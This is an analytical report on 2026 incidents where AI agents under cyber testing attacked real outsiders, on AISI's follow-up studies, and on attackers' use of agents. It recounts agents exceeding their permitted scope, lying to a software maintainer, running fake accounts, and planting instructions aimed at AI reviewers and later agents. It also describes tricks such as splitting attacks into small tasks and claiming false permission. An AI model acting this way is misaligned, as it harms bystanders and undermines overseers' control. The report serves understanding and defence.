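Much less is known about Meta's test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported on 5 August that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in "a third-party service", according to a Reuters story in The News, and said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page notes that Meta did not publicly confirm which model was involved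 or the fuller account of what happened inside the breached company. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular, according to OODA Loop.

Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". The statement leaves out what Meta had told the model, whether the model took its target for a simulation, and how long the breach went unnoticed. On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for the full instructions, a timeline and complete transcripts. She also asked whether anyone had watched the test as it ran and whether Meta had told any federal agency.

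Irregular is the better source on the cause. It is a Tel Aviv company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. It had announced its work for Meta in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional. It describes a test in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, and missed a little-known real domain that matched it.

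Models from "a few" of Irregular's customers targeted that domain. Meta's model may well have attacked the same company as Opus 4.7, though neither developer has named its victim. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with "ctf" ("capture the flag") in the name at the company it attacked, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. They could also have come from the other Claude runs.

Irregular and both developers agree that the connection was open, but how it came to be open is less clear. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration in one place and a misunderstanding between the two companies in another. Irregular says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and promises to document each setup more clearly with its customers. Each side may have had a different idea of what the test required, but neither says so.

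Irregular also traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a different scenario in each incident. Irregular's post is mostly about the mistaken company name and doesn't mention the PyPI attack. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and its September version is less flattering to Anthropic.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that OpenAI had also blamed an Irregular misconfiguration for an incident in one of the two outside tests it reported on 4 August. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had cautioned that two such reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's report adds less evidence of a pattern than it seems to, because it involves the same testing firm's mistake. But it does show that models from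 different developers found the same open connection and used it in much the same way. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in.

Anthropic found its cases when OpenAI's announcement led it to search. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular reviewed its logs and told Meta. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta might not have learned of their cases for a long time.

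### Open doors and broken locks

OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to get onto the internet. Anthropic says its models used "an open path", and Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape". Mathew's description of AI systems breaking out of their sandboxes is therefore accurate for OpenAI but imprecise for Anthropic and Meta. Blunt Rochester's letter is similarly imprecise in referring to the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access.

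The distinction between using an open connection and breaking out of a sandbox is a little blurred, though. Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection, but Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model did so through the machines it was attacking. In later simulations, Anthropic gave models tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. A model that uses an open connection may also try to get past a barrier, so the difference depends partly on what barriers the testers had left in place.

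The distinction hardly matters for attacks by outsiders, because a criminal's agent would have internet access from the start and would not need to escape. The danger depends on what the agent can do to a target, and here the Claude cases are in one way more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. Each Claude run involved one model, not hundreds, and it got in through weak passwords and other basic errors, which very many organizations have. However, Irregular says that the domain in its test lacked several common security practices, so the cases are weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a well-defended network.

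For an agency's own agents, wrongly configured connections are probably a bigger danger than zero-days because they are much more common. Cossa's call for accurate inventories applies here too, since both Anthropic and Irregular believed the test machines were isolated and neither had checked well enough.

The "three major AI companies" behind Mathew's remarks were most likely OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is an inference based on all three having disclosed incidents by 10 August and Fortune (2026) having grouped them together four days earlier. His main worry, that the agents had communicated with one another, fits only OpenAI's case, as does the 13-hour takeover. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to coordinate with other agents, and Meta mentioned one model.

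### The charge of advertising

These disclosures invite cynicism. Companies told their models to hack something, left the internet connected, and then announced that the models had hacked something. A story about an AI that is hard to contain also makes the product look powerful, including to officials who buy cyber tools. Irregular, which sells testing, concluded that the incidents demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing". When Meta's disclosure followed, Willison (2026) introduced the news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before".

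The point about containment is right. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents almost immediately.

The claim that the disclosures were advertising is weaker. Meta said very little, and Irregular says the main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's abilities. Anthropic's July post is partly promotional, since it includes a comparison to OpenAI and reports that Anthropic's newest model behaved well. But the September reassessment undid much of that. It also disclosed that Anthropic had left some training out of the released version of Mythos 5, including exercises that reward a model for accepting failure on an impossible task. Employees had found that version more usable, and the company now calls the decision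 a mistake. Anthropic cites the findings to support its call to pace AI development, so readers may want to discount its conclusions a little, but few companies would choose to advertise themselves with findings like these.

Outsiders use Claude through Anthropic's service and would have to get past its filters, so the argument that attackers can also work without safeguards is only partly true of Claude. A weaker model that anyone can download might be able to carry out the basic techniques in these cases, though Anthropic's experiments did not test that.

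Opus 4.7 held back when it learned that it had no permission, so a simpler method for attackers is to tell a model falsely that it has permission. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In all of those runs, the model had first concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

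## The UK AI Security Institute's test on the open internet

Two weeks before the Tampa panel, agents in another test attacked outsiders, this time after testers had deliberately given them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models to find out what harm they could do, including if criminals used them. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent in one of its cyber evaluations tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software and invented people to vouch for it. AISI disclosed this on 4 August, six days before Mathew spoke.

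### How the institute ran the test

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise was meant to be a routine comparison of a new cyber range with one AISI already used. A cyber range is a simulated network that stands in for a real organization's. The agents had to break into it and retrieve a flag. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on the two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind the PyPI attack, accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44.

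Each agent worked in a sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems but not from the internet. AISI wanted to measure the most that a model could do, so it gave the agents the internet access a human attacker would have and switched off the developers' usual filters. AISI says both choices were common practice in tests of advanced models. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions.

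Some of the instructions also mistakenly put part of the simulated network off limits even though the intended solution ran through it, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it had no way to win within the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs in which it received these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved most seriously on tasks they could not solve. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because AISI found that agents also targeted outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

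On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* pointed out that this was odd because the agents already had a legitimate connection. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

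AISI's one-hour response was much faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the hour is counted from the alert, and the activity had begun three days before that. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent in the worst run kept attacking until it had used up its budget, so the shutdown may have come too late to stop that run.

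### What the agents did

In that run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. It then guessed that its simulated target used software from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and searched there for a project that matched the theme of the exercise. It chose a real project with no connection to the test and proposed a change to its code with malware hidden inside. For the attack to work, the maintainer (the person who looks after the project) had to accept the change. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

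An outside developer, whom SC Media later identified as 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used a second fake account to endorse the code. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two accounts' comments so that the second would look like "independent feedback". It also emailed people under invented names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The maintainer never accepted the code.

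Anthropic also reviewed the records of eight other runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope. XenoSpectrum reports that the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them and tried to influence any AI system that might review its code in five. It also published a fake payment page and tried to log in to a real developer's account. AISI said that no agent had attacked its systems or tried to break out of the sandbox. The password guessing appears slightly inconsistent with that statement unless the computer was the agents' own machine inside the sandbox, which seems most likely.

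AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The malware did run at least once, when a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. Mythos 5 also sometimes held back from more extensive hacking, according to Risky Bulletin. But AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. This complicates Cossa's plan to automate parts of change management, because people reading a proposed change stopped this attack, and the model had prepared for AI reviewers too.

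### Why 8% is not a rate for deployed models

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
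| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8% depends heavily on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each had misbehaved at its observed rate, the figure would have been between 3% and 4%. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safe because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Sol would have no incidents in nine runs about three times in four.

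An agency cannot use these shares to estimate how often a model on sale to the public would do the same. Customers get the model with its filters on, and few of them set it a hacking task that takes many hours and may be impossible. Some agents also found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the 10 affected runs are not independent results. However, the count covers only actions on the live internet, so it may leave out runs in which Mythos 5 broke its instructions inside the simulated network.

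In August, AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That was fair at the time, but the Medicare break-in, which became public in September, has weakened it.

### How separate runs made contact

AISI meant each run to be a separate attempt at the challenge. But every agent could read and write public web pages, and agents with the same task tended to look in the same places. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

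It is hard to tell how much the agents were conversing with each other. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, describes a shared GitHub repository that agents from different runs used as a message board, which suggests messages in both directions. AISI's summary mentions only one agent making offers and others accepting them. According to Risky Bulletin, Sol probably came across material left by Mythos 5. If so, Sol's one bad run may have had more to do with that material than with Sol itself, and one company's model had affected the test of another's.

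AISI's test is a second case, after OpenAI's, of the unprompted communication that worried Mathew most, and it strengthens his point. The model came from a different developer, so OpenAI's training alone can't explain the behavior. The agents also didn't need a shared internal service like the one that carried OpenAI's message board, because any page that two agents can both edit will do. But AISI's case involved at most a handful of runs, compared with about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's, and nothing in AISI's summary suggests that the agents divided up work.

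Some of the messages were also lies. In the worst run, the agent posted a fake automated notice for the next AI agent to read, saying that the first agent's code had been approved. An agency that lets its agents read one another's messages would therefore have to worry about agents deceiving one another as well as cooperating.

Many people in the Tampa audience may have known the test from *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data*, a report by Defense One, which covers the US military. "Conspired" is too strong for what AISI reported. The article also said that agents had misbehaved in 19 tests, but AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs. It described an OpenAI model creating a series of agents that shared a GitHub account and built malware together. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's count of two actions in a single OpenAI run. The reporter may have included details from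 another case, since CyberScoop covered a private testing company's incident alongside AISI's.

### The institute's interpretation

AISI said that no model had escaped a sandbox, so Mathew's description of systems breaking out doesn't apply to this test. AISI also accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

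AISI still found the behavior worrying. In its technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, it called this "the first time AISI has seen deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting. AISI was unsure how far Mythos 5 had understood that the people were real.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. That access explains how they could reach outsiders, but it does little to explain why Mythos 5 lied to the people it reached. The other six models had the same access in 79 runs, and only one of those runs went wrong. However, some of the six may have been less able to mount such an attack, so the comparison probably makes them look better behaved than they are.

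### New rules and simulated repeats

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and was resuming most of its testing, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in August that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

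AISI then studied the behavior in a simulation, with another AI model playing the network and everyone on it. It wrote 100 scenarios in which a model takes over a hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In the 10 scenarios where Astra had done this most, it usually asked the operator for permission at some point. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took that as permission.

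In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues extended the test to eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 attempted the full attack in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. Like July's figures, these don't show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring it out.

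The same team added up to 16 statements to Mythos 5's summary of its own work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then replayed the July attack from the point where the model was about to submit its code. Mythos 5 carried on in every replay, even with all 16 statements, although when asked separately it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it carried on in only 3 of 25 replays. In Astra's 10 worst scenarios, adding a one-sentence rule that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope also cut attacks, from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

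This supports Mathew's advice to set clear boundaries for agents, although a rule still leaves some attacks that only a technical barrier would stop. It also suggests that telling an agent the facts and trusting it to draw the right conclusion is a poor substitute for a rule. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was a character planted by the testers, even though many real developers use such tools.

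The newer Claude models did far better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test of their conduct, though Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might be more careful on a real network. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the eight models under test, to run the simulations and classify what the models did. METR is reviewing the incident independently and will have access to the transcripts.

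## Attackers who use AI agents

Greenwell said in Tampa that adversaries already use widely available AI tools to find flaws in US systems, GovCIO Media & Research reported. These adversaries intend to use AI to attack real organizations, which nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or AISI intended. AI companies and security firms have published enough cases to test most of Greenwell's claim.

### The March threat assessment

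The *Annual Threat Assessment*, a report that Congress requires every year, gives the intelligence community's official view of threats. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) says little about AI in cyberattacks. It says that AI "has the potential to" influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, in a sentence that also covers weapons design and drones. Its separate section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI.

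In that section, the analysts wrote that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups, "almost certainly" will continue their malicious activities. On the intelligence community's standard scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, but here it applies only to the hacking continuing. The phrase "has the potential to" is not on the scale, and it leaves open whether attackers were already using AI. The analysts also noted that ransomware groups were moving to faster attacks in higher volume. They gave no cause for this shift, which either AI agents or other kinds of automation would produce.

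Greenwell's claim five months later was therefore stronger than the intelligence community's published view. The difference may not mean much, because the public version leaves out classified material and AI models became much better at hacking between March and August. Still, the omission is a little odd, since a detailed account of a Chinese state group attacking with an AI agent had been public since November.

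Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says she cited a Chinese-run extortion operation from August 2025 as an example of what to expect. The perpetrators had used "an AI tool" against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. She was probably referring to a case that Anthropic published that same month. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says humans "remained very much in the loop" in that case. Anthropic's later summary of the case doesn't mention China. Gabbard may have had other information, or someone may have confused the case with the Chinese campaign that Anthropic discovered a month later.

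### A Chinese campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified the victims and the authorities.

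The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets Claude run commands on a computer. They built a system around it that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like ordinary security work on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. The following summer, Anthropic found that its test models could also be swayed by supposed permission.

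Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A person gave Claude a target, and Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote a report. A person read the report and decided whether to attack. People also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and what data to take.

Those decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a stolen database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the result. By those figures, people supplied about 1% to 14% of the working time. These percentages don't reflect the importance of their choices, which determined whether an intrusion happened at all.

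The estimate is also limited because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. It inferred Claude's share from the speed and volume of requests, and did not explain how it counted. The estimate would miss any work that the operators did by hand or with another company's model. For example, Anthropic believes that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and it could not have seen what those teams did. The true human share was probably higher than 10% to 20%, but how much higher is hard to say.

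Claude also made mistakes that a competent human hacker would probably not make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". This may partly explain why attacks on about 30 targets led to only a handful of intrusions, but most hacking campaigns fail against most of their targets.

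Security researchers were skeptical of the report when it came out. Companies that investigate intrusions normally publish the technical traces attackers leave, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, so that other organizations can search their own networks for them, but Anthropic didn't publish any. It also gave no evidence for blaming China. Critics noted that the attackers mostly used standard, freely available programs, and some suspected the report was marketing by a company that recommends AI for cyber defense.

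The complaint about missing evidence is fair, since the attribution and the 80% to 90% figure depend on Anthropic's word. The complaint that the attackers used ordinary tools is weaker, because Anthropic made the same point and considered it bad news. If one group can run a campaign like this with free programs and a commercial model, many others can copy it. The suspicion that Anthropic was marketing its product is as weak here as it is for the company's 2026 test disclosures, because the findings do little to make the product look good.

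### Four questions about autonomy

This campaign can be compared with later ones by asking who chose the target, who planned the attack, who executed it and who approved the important steps. If a person did all of that and used a model to write a phishing email, AI was only an assistant. At the other extreme, agents plan and execute an autonomous attack without needing human approval at any step.

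The Chinese campaign falls between the two. People chose the targets, laid out the stages and approved the move from each stage to the next. Within each stage, Claude worked out the steps and carried out most of them, running autonomously for hours at a time.

The cases published during 2026 increasingly involved autonomous use of AI. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who mostly used AI to be more productive in researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described use on an "industrial scale". In September, Anthropic said that every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted the Chinese group's way of working.

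### Russian espionage

The best-supported 2026 case is a Russian spying operation that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls GTG-20006. Anthropic said its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, most in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, as well as people connected to US foreign policy.

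Anthropic found that the attackers had stolen mail from at least eight organizations and the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa, and compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels to reach particular guests.

The most significant part of the operation was an automated loop for evading detection. Security products usually catch malware by recognizing something they have seen before, so a hacker whose malware has been recognized has to rewrite it, which takes time and money. The Russian group gave this work to agents, which watched for signs that a security product had recognized a tool, then rebuilt the tool repeatedly until nothing detected it. Anthropic concluded that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than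 defenders can write them.

People chose the targets, designed the workflows and reviewed what the agents stole. They stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. Agents did most of the routine execution, but Claude carried out parts of the intrusions "under the actor's direction". Anthropic doesn't describe any formal approvals like the Chinese group's, and the rebuilding loop apparently needed no such approval.

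This account deserves more trust than the one from 2025 because Anthropic named the malware and published traces that others can look for. Microsoft had also described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, two months before Anthropic's report. But Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to how most criminals use AI.

### Two cases from Google

Google reported the next case on 8 September. An intruder, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there that collected thousands of login credentials belonging to other organizations and people in less than six hours. A person carried out the first break-in, although The Hacker News' headline, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), mentions only the agents.

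It is less clear whether the intruder or the agents planned the theft. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says agents were used to "plan, build, and carry out" the campaign. But SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the intruder assembled the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and that prepared playbooks drove the scanning and the theft. By that account, the intruder supplied the plan and the agents filled in the details. The agents did handle problems without an operator, for example by changing their network addresses as they went.

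The second case came closer to Mathew's forecast. On 16 November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI ran the whole intrusion without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It watches for patches to widely used software, works out what flaw each patch fixes, writes an attack and launches it. Victims' data on one of the attackers' servers suggests that the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites.

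"First" needs some qualification because computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s, although a worm repeats an attack that its programmer wrote, and this system wrote its own. "No human" also needs some qualification because somebody built the system, and its configuration file contained instructions in Russian on where to enter the access keys for AI services. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) leaves this out when it summarizes the news as criminal agents breaking in "unaided". It is not known whether a person selected the French sites or the system attacked whatever it found unpatched.

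Even with those qualifications, the case meets the definition of an autonomous attack, because an agent planned and executed it without needing anyone to approve the steps. The attack also used some models that the attackers ran on their own machines, where no AI company could detect the misuse or ban the attackers. Google expects other attackers to adopt such systems, and OpenAI made a similar prediction about groups of agents in August.

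But nothing published suggests that it was a major attack. The known targets were websites, not power grids or intelligence networks. Google also found that such tools leave conspicuous traces because they work fast at the expense of stealth. That would be a serious drawback for a spy who wants to stay inside a defense network for a year, but it might not matter to a criminal who plans to leave the same day.

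| Case | Who chose the target | Who planned | Who executed | Who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | People | People set the stages, Claude the steps | Mostly Claude | People, between stages |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | People | People designed the workflows | Mostly agents | People reviewed stolen data; none needed to rebuild malware |
| Credential theft, 2026 | A person chose the first victim | Accounts differ | A person broke in, agents did the rest | Nobody, for routine problems |
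| exploit_agent, 2026 | Unknown | The system | The system | Nobody |

A more autonomous agent doesn't always do more damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a messaging app to give orders to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent found its own targets, obtained tools and started attacks without human intervention. By the four questions, it was at least as autonomous as exploit_agent, because it is known to have selected targets as well. But the attacks with a confirmed effect were ones the hacker carried out by hand.

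### How far Greenwell's claim holds

The evidence supports the phrase "widely available". Anthropic found that attackers had used its ordinary commercial models, and found no hacking with its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos. Other attackers used free frameworks such as PentAGI, which automate most of an intrusion for anyone who downloads them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is a broad assumption, and his employer sells security services, but hackers have probably taken up AI as other programmers have.

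There is less public evidence about American targets. In the clearest example, from Google's November report, analysts saw PentAGI and a similar free framework, CAIRN, in activity aimed at a US aerospace organization. Otto doesn't say who was behind it or whether they got in. Google also mentioned a group linked to China that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. The Russian operation targeted people connected to US foreign policy, which is quite different from finding flaws in "U.S. systems". None of this was public when Greenwell spoke. He may well have been relying on classified reports. The later cases make his claim more plausible but don't confirm it.

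Greenwell's emphasis on vulnerabilities may be too narrow. Anthropic argued in September that commentators worry too much about AI writing new attacks and not enough about how it speeds up and broadens everything else attackers do. Many of its cases began with a stolen password or a deceptive message. Faster patching, his main recommendation, doesn't prevent either.

Some of the clearest examples involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords developers had mistakenly left inside. Those passwords, along with others from a second source, enabled most of that member's confirmed break-ins. Another affiliate breached a software provider and used that access to take the data of roughly 200 of its customers. That affiliate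 then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents "performed nearly all of the work".

These attackers would not have counted as sophisticated a few years ago. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the dangerous users now stood out for their "orchestration", or how well they organized AI to do the work, rather than for their technical skill. Investigators have long used the quality of an attack to judge who was behind it. An agency that still does so could easily mistake a criminal for a foreign government.

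Company reports, however, cover only what each company can observe. Anthropic sees people who use Claude, and Google sees its own services and the clients who call in its investigators. A careful intelligence service that ran its own model and was never caught would appear in neither company's reports. The public record therefore probably undercounts the adversaries that concern Greenwell most and overrepresents careless ones, such as a ShinyHunters affiliate who left passwords and a server's address exposed.

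### The 13-hour case

The 13-hour takeover that Mathew described was very probably part of the Hugging Face breach, since the figure matches the one in Willison's timeline of OpenAI's Black Hat talk. If so, it was neither a criminal attack nor an agreed test, and it was the same incident as the one in which agents left notes for one another. Shrader tells the takeover story straight after the one about the notes and introduces it with "also", as if it were a separate incident.

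The agents' control was limited, according to OpenAI's technical report. Around midnight on 11 July, they gained read-only administrator-level access to a cluster, which let them list its contents but not change them. Early the next morning, they gained the ability to make changes in a separate, connected cluster. Hugging Face's systems blocked another agent's attempt to use one machine's credentials to look more widely.

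Judged by the four questions, the breach was more autonomous than any deliberate attack in the table. Agents chose Hugging Face as the target, planned the intrusion and carried it out, and no person approved it.

Mathew could have used a real criminal attack to illustrate his point about speed. Unit 42 investigated a break-in in which one attacker's AI agents seized root credentials and reached the master keys to a company's AI systems in less than 10 hours. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that human operators would typically need about two weeks. This case is the closest alternative source for Mathew's remark, but the number of hours doesn't match his.

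The attacker told the victim's negotiators that AI agents had carried out every stage of the attack. Extortionists have good reason to exaggerate during ransom talks, but eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that investigators found independent signs of AI, including several agents running in parallel. The attacker also had an agent write the victim an 80-page audit of its security failings.

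One of the ShinyHunters break-ins was even faster. Anthropic found that the intruder went from one developer's stolen token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

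## AI-found software flaws and faster patching

Cossa's forecast that agencies will be "surging patches for at least two years" depends on how quickly people and AI models find flaws and how quickly those flaws are fixed. According to Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026), Greenwell told the same conference that software makers were issuing patches "at a rate that we've never seen before" and that his staff were working very hard to keep up.

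A large number of patches is both a benefit and a problem for an official who says "We can't afford the downtime", but an agency that leaves a system unpatched to avoid interrupting it also leaves the flaw in place.

### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a software flaw normally confirms it and then tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes and releases a patch. Organizations that use the software test the patch before installing it, because a repair to one program can break another. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker releases one sooner.

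The period between a patch's release and its installation is especially dangerous because attackers no longer have to find the flaw independently. They can learn of it from the patch, as the exploit_agent system that Google reported in November did, and then attack organizations that have not installed the patch. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, and used the warning to justify new deadlines (CISA, 2026).

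Testing takes part of that time, and some agencies now do less of it. Colin Hankey, the CIO responsible for the State Department's part of the intelligence community, said the pace of patches and alerts forces his staff to accept more risk "because the time just isn't there". They can't always work out what a patch will do to their systems before they install it. He called this "very scary", but also asked what risk an agency accepts by not patching.

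A patch may also fail to fix the flaw. Mathew told the conference that a DIA security tool had found a zero-day in a commercial product. The vendor took several weeks to issue a patch. A second scan showed that the patch didn't work, and officials had to go back to the vendor before it corrected the flaw.

According to Shrader, Cossa told a similar story in which a routine security tool at the NGA found a zero-day in a widely used commercial product, and the resulting patch protected organizations beyond the Department of War and the intelligence community. This could be the same case Mathew described, since the published reports of the conference disagree elsewhere about who said what. But the two accounts involve different agencies, and only Mathew's includes a failed patch. Neither Cossa nor Mathew is reported to have named the product, given the date, or said that the tool used AI, so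 their accounts are weak evidence about AI's ability to find flaws. They are better evidence of how much agencies depend on their suppliers, since in Mathew's case the DIA knew about the flaw for weeks and could do nothing to remove it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

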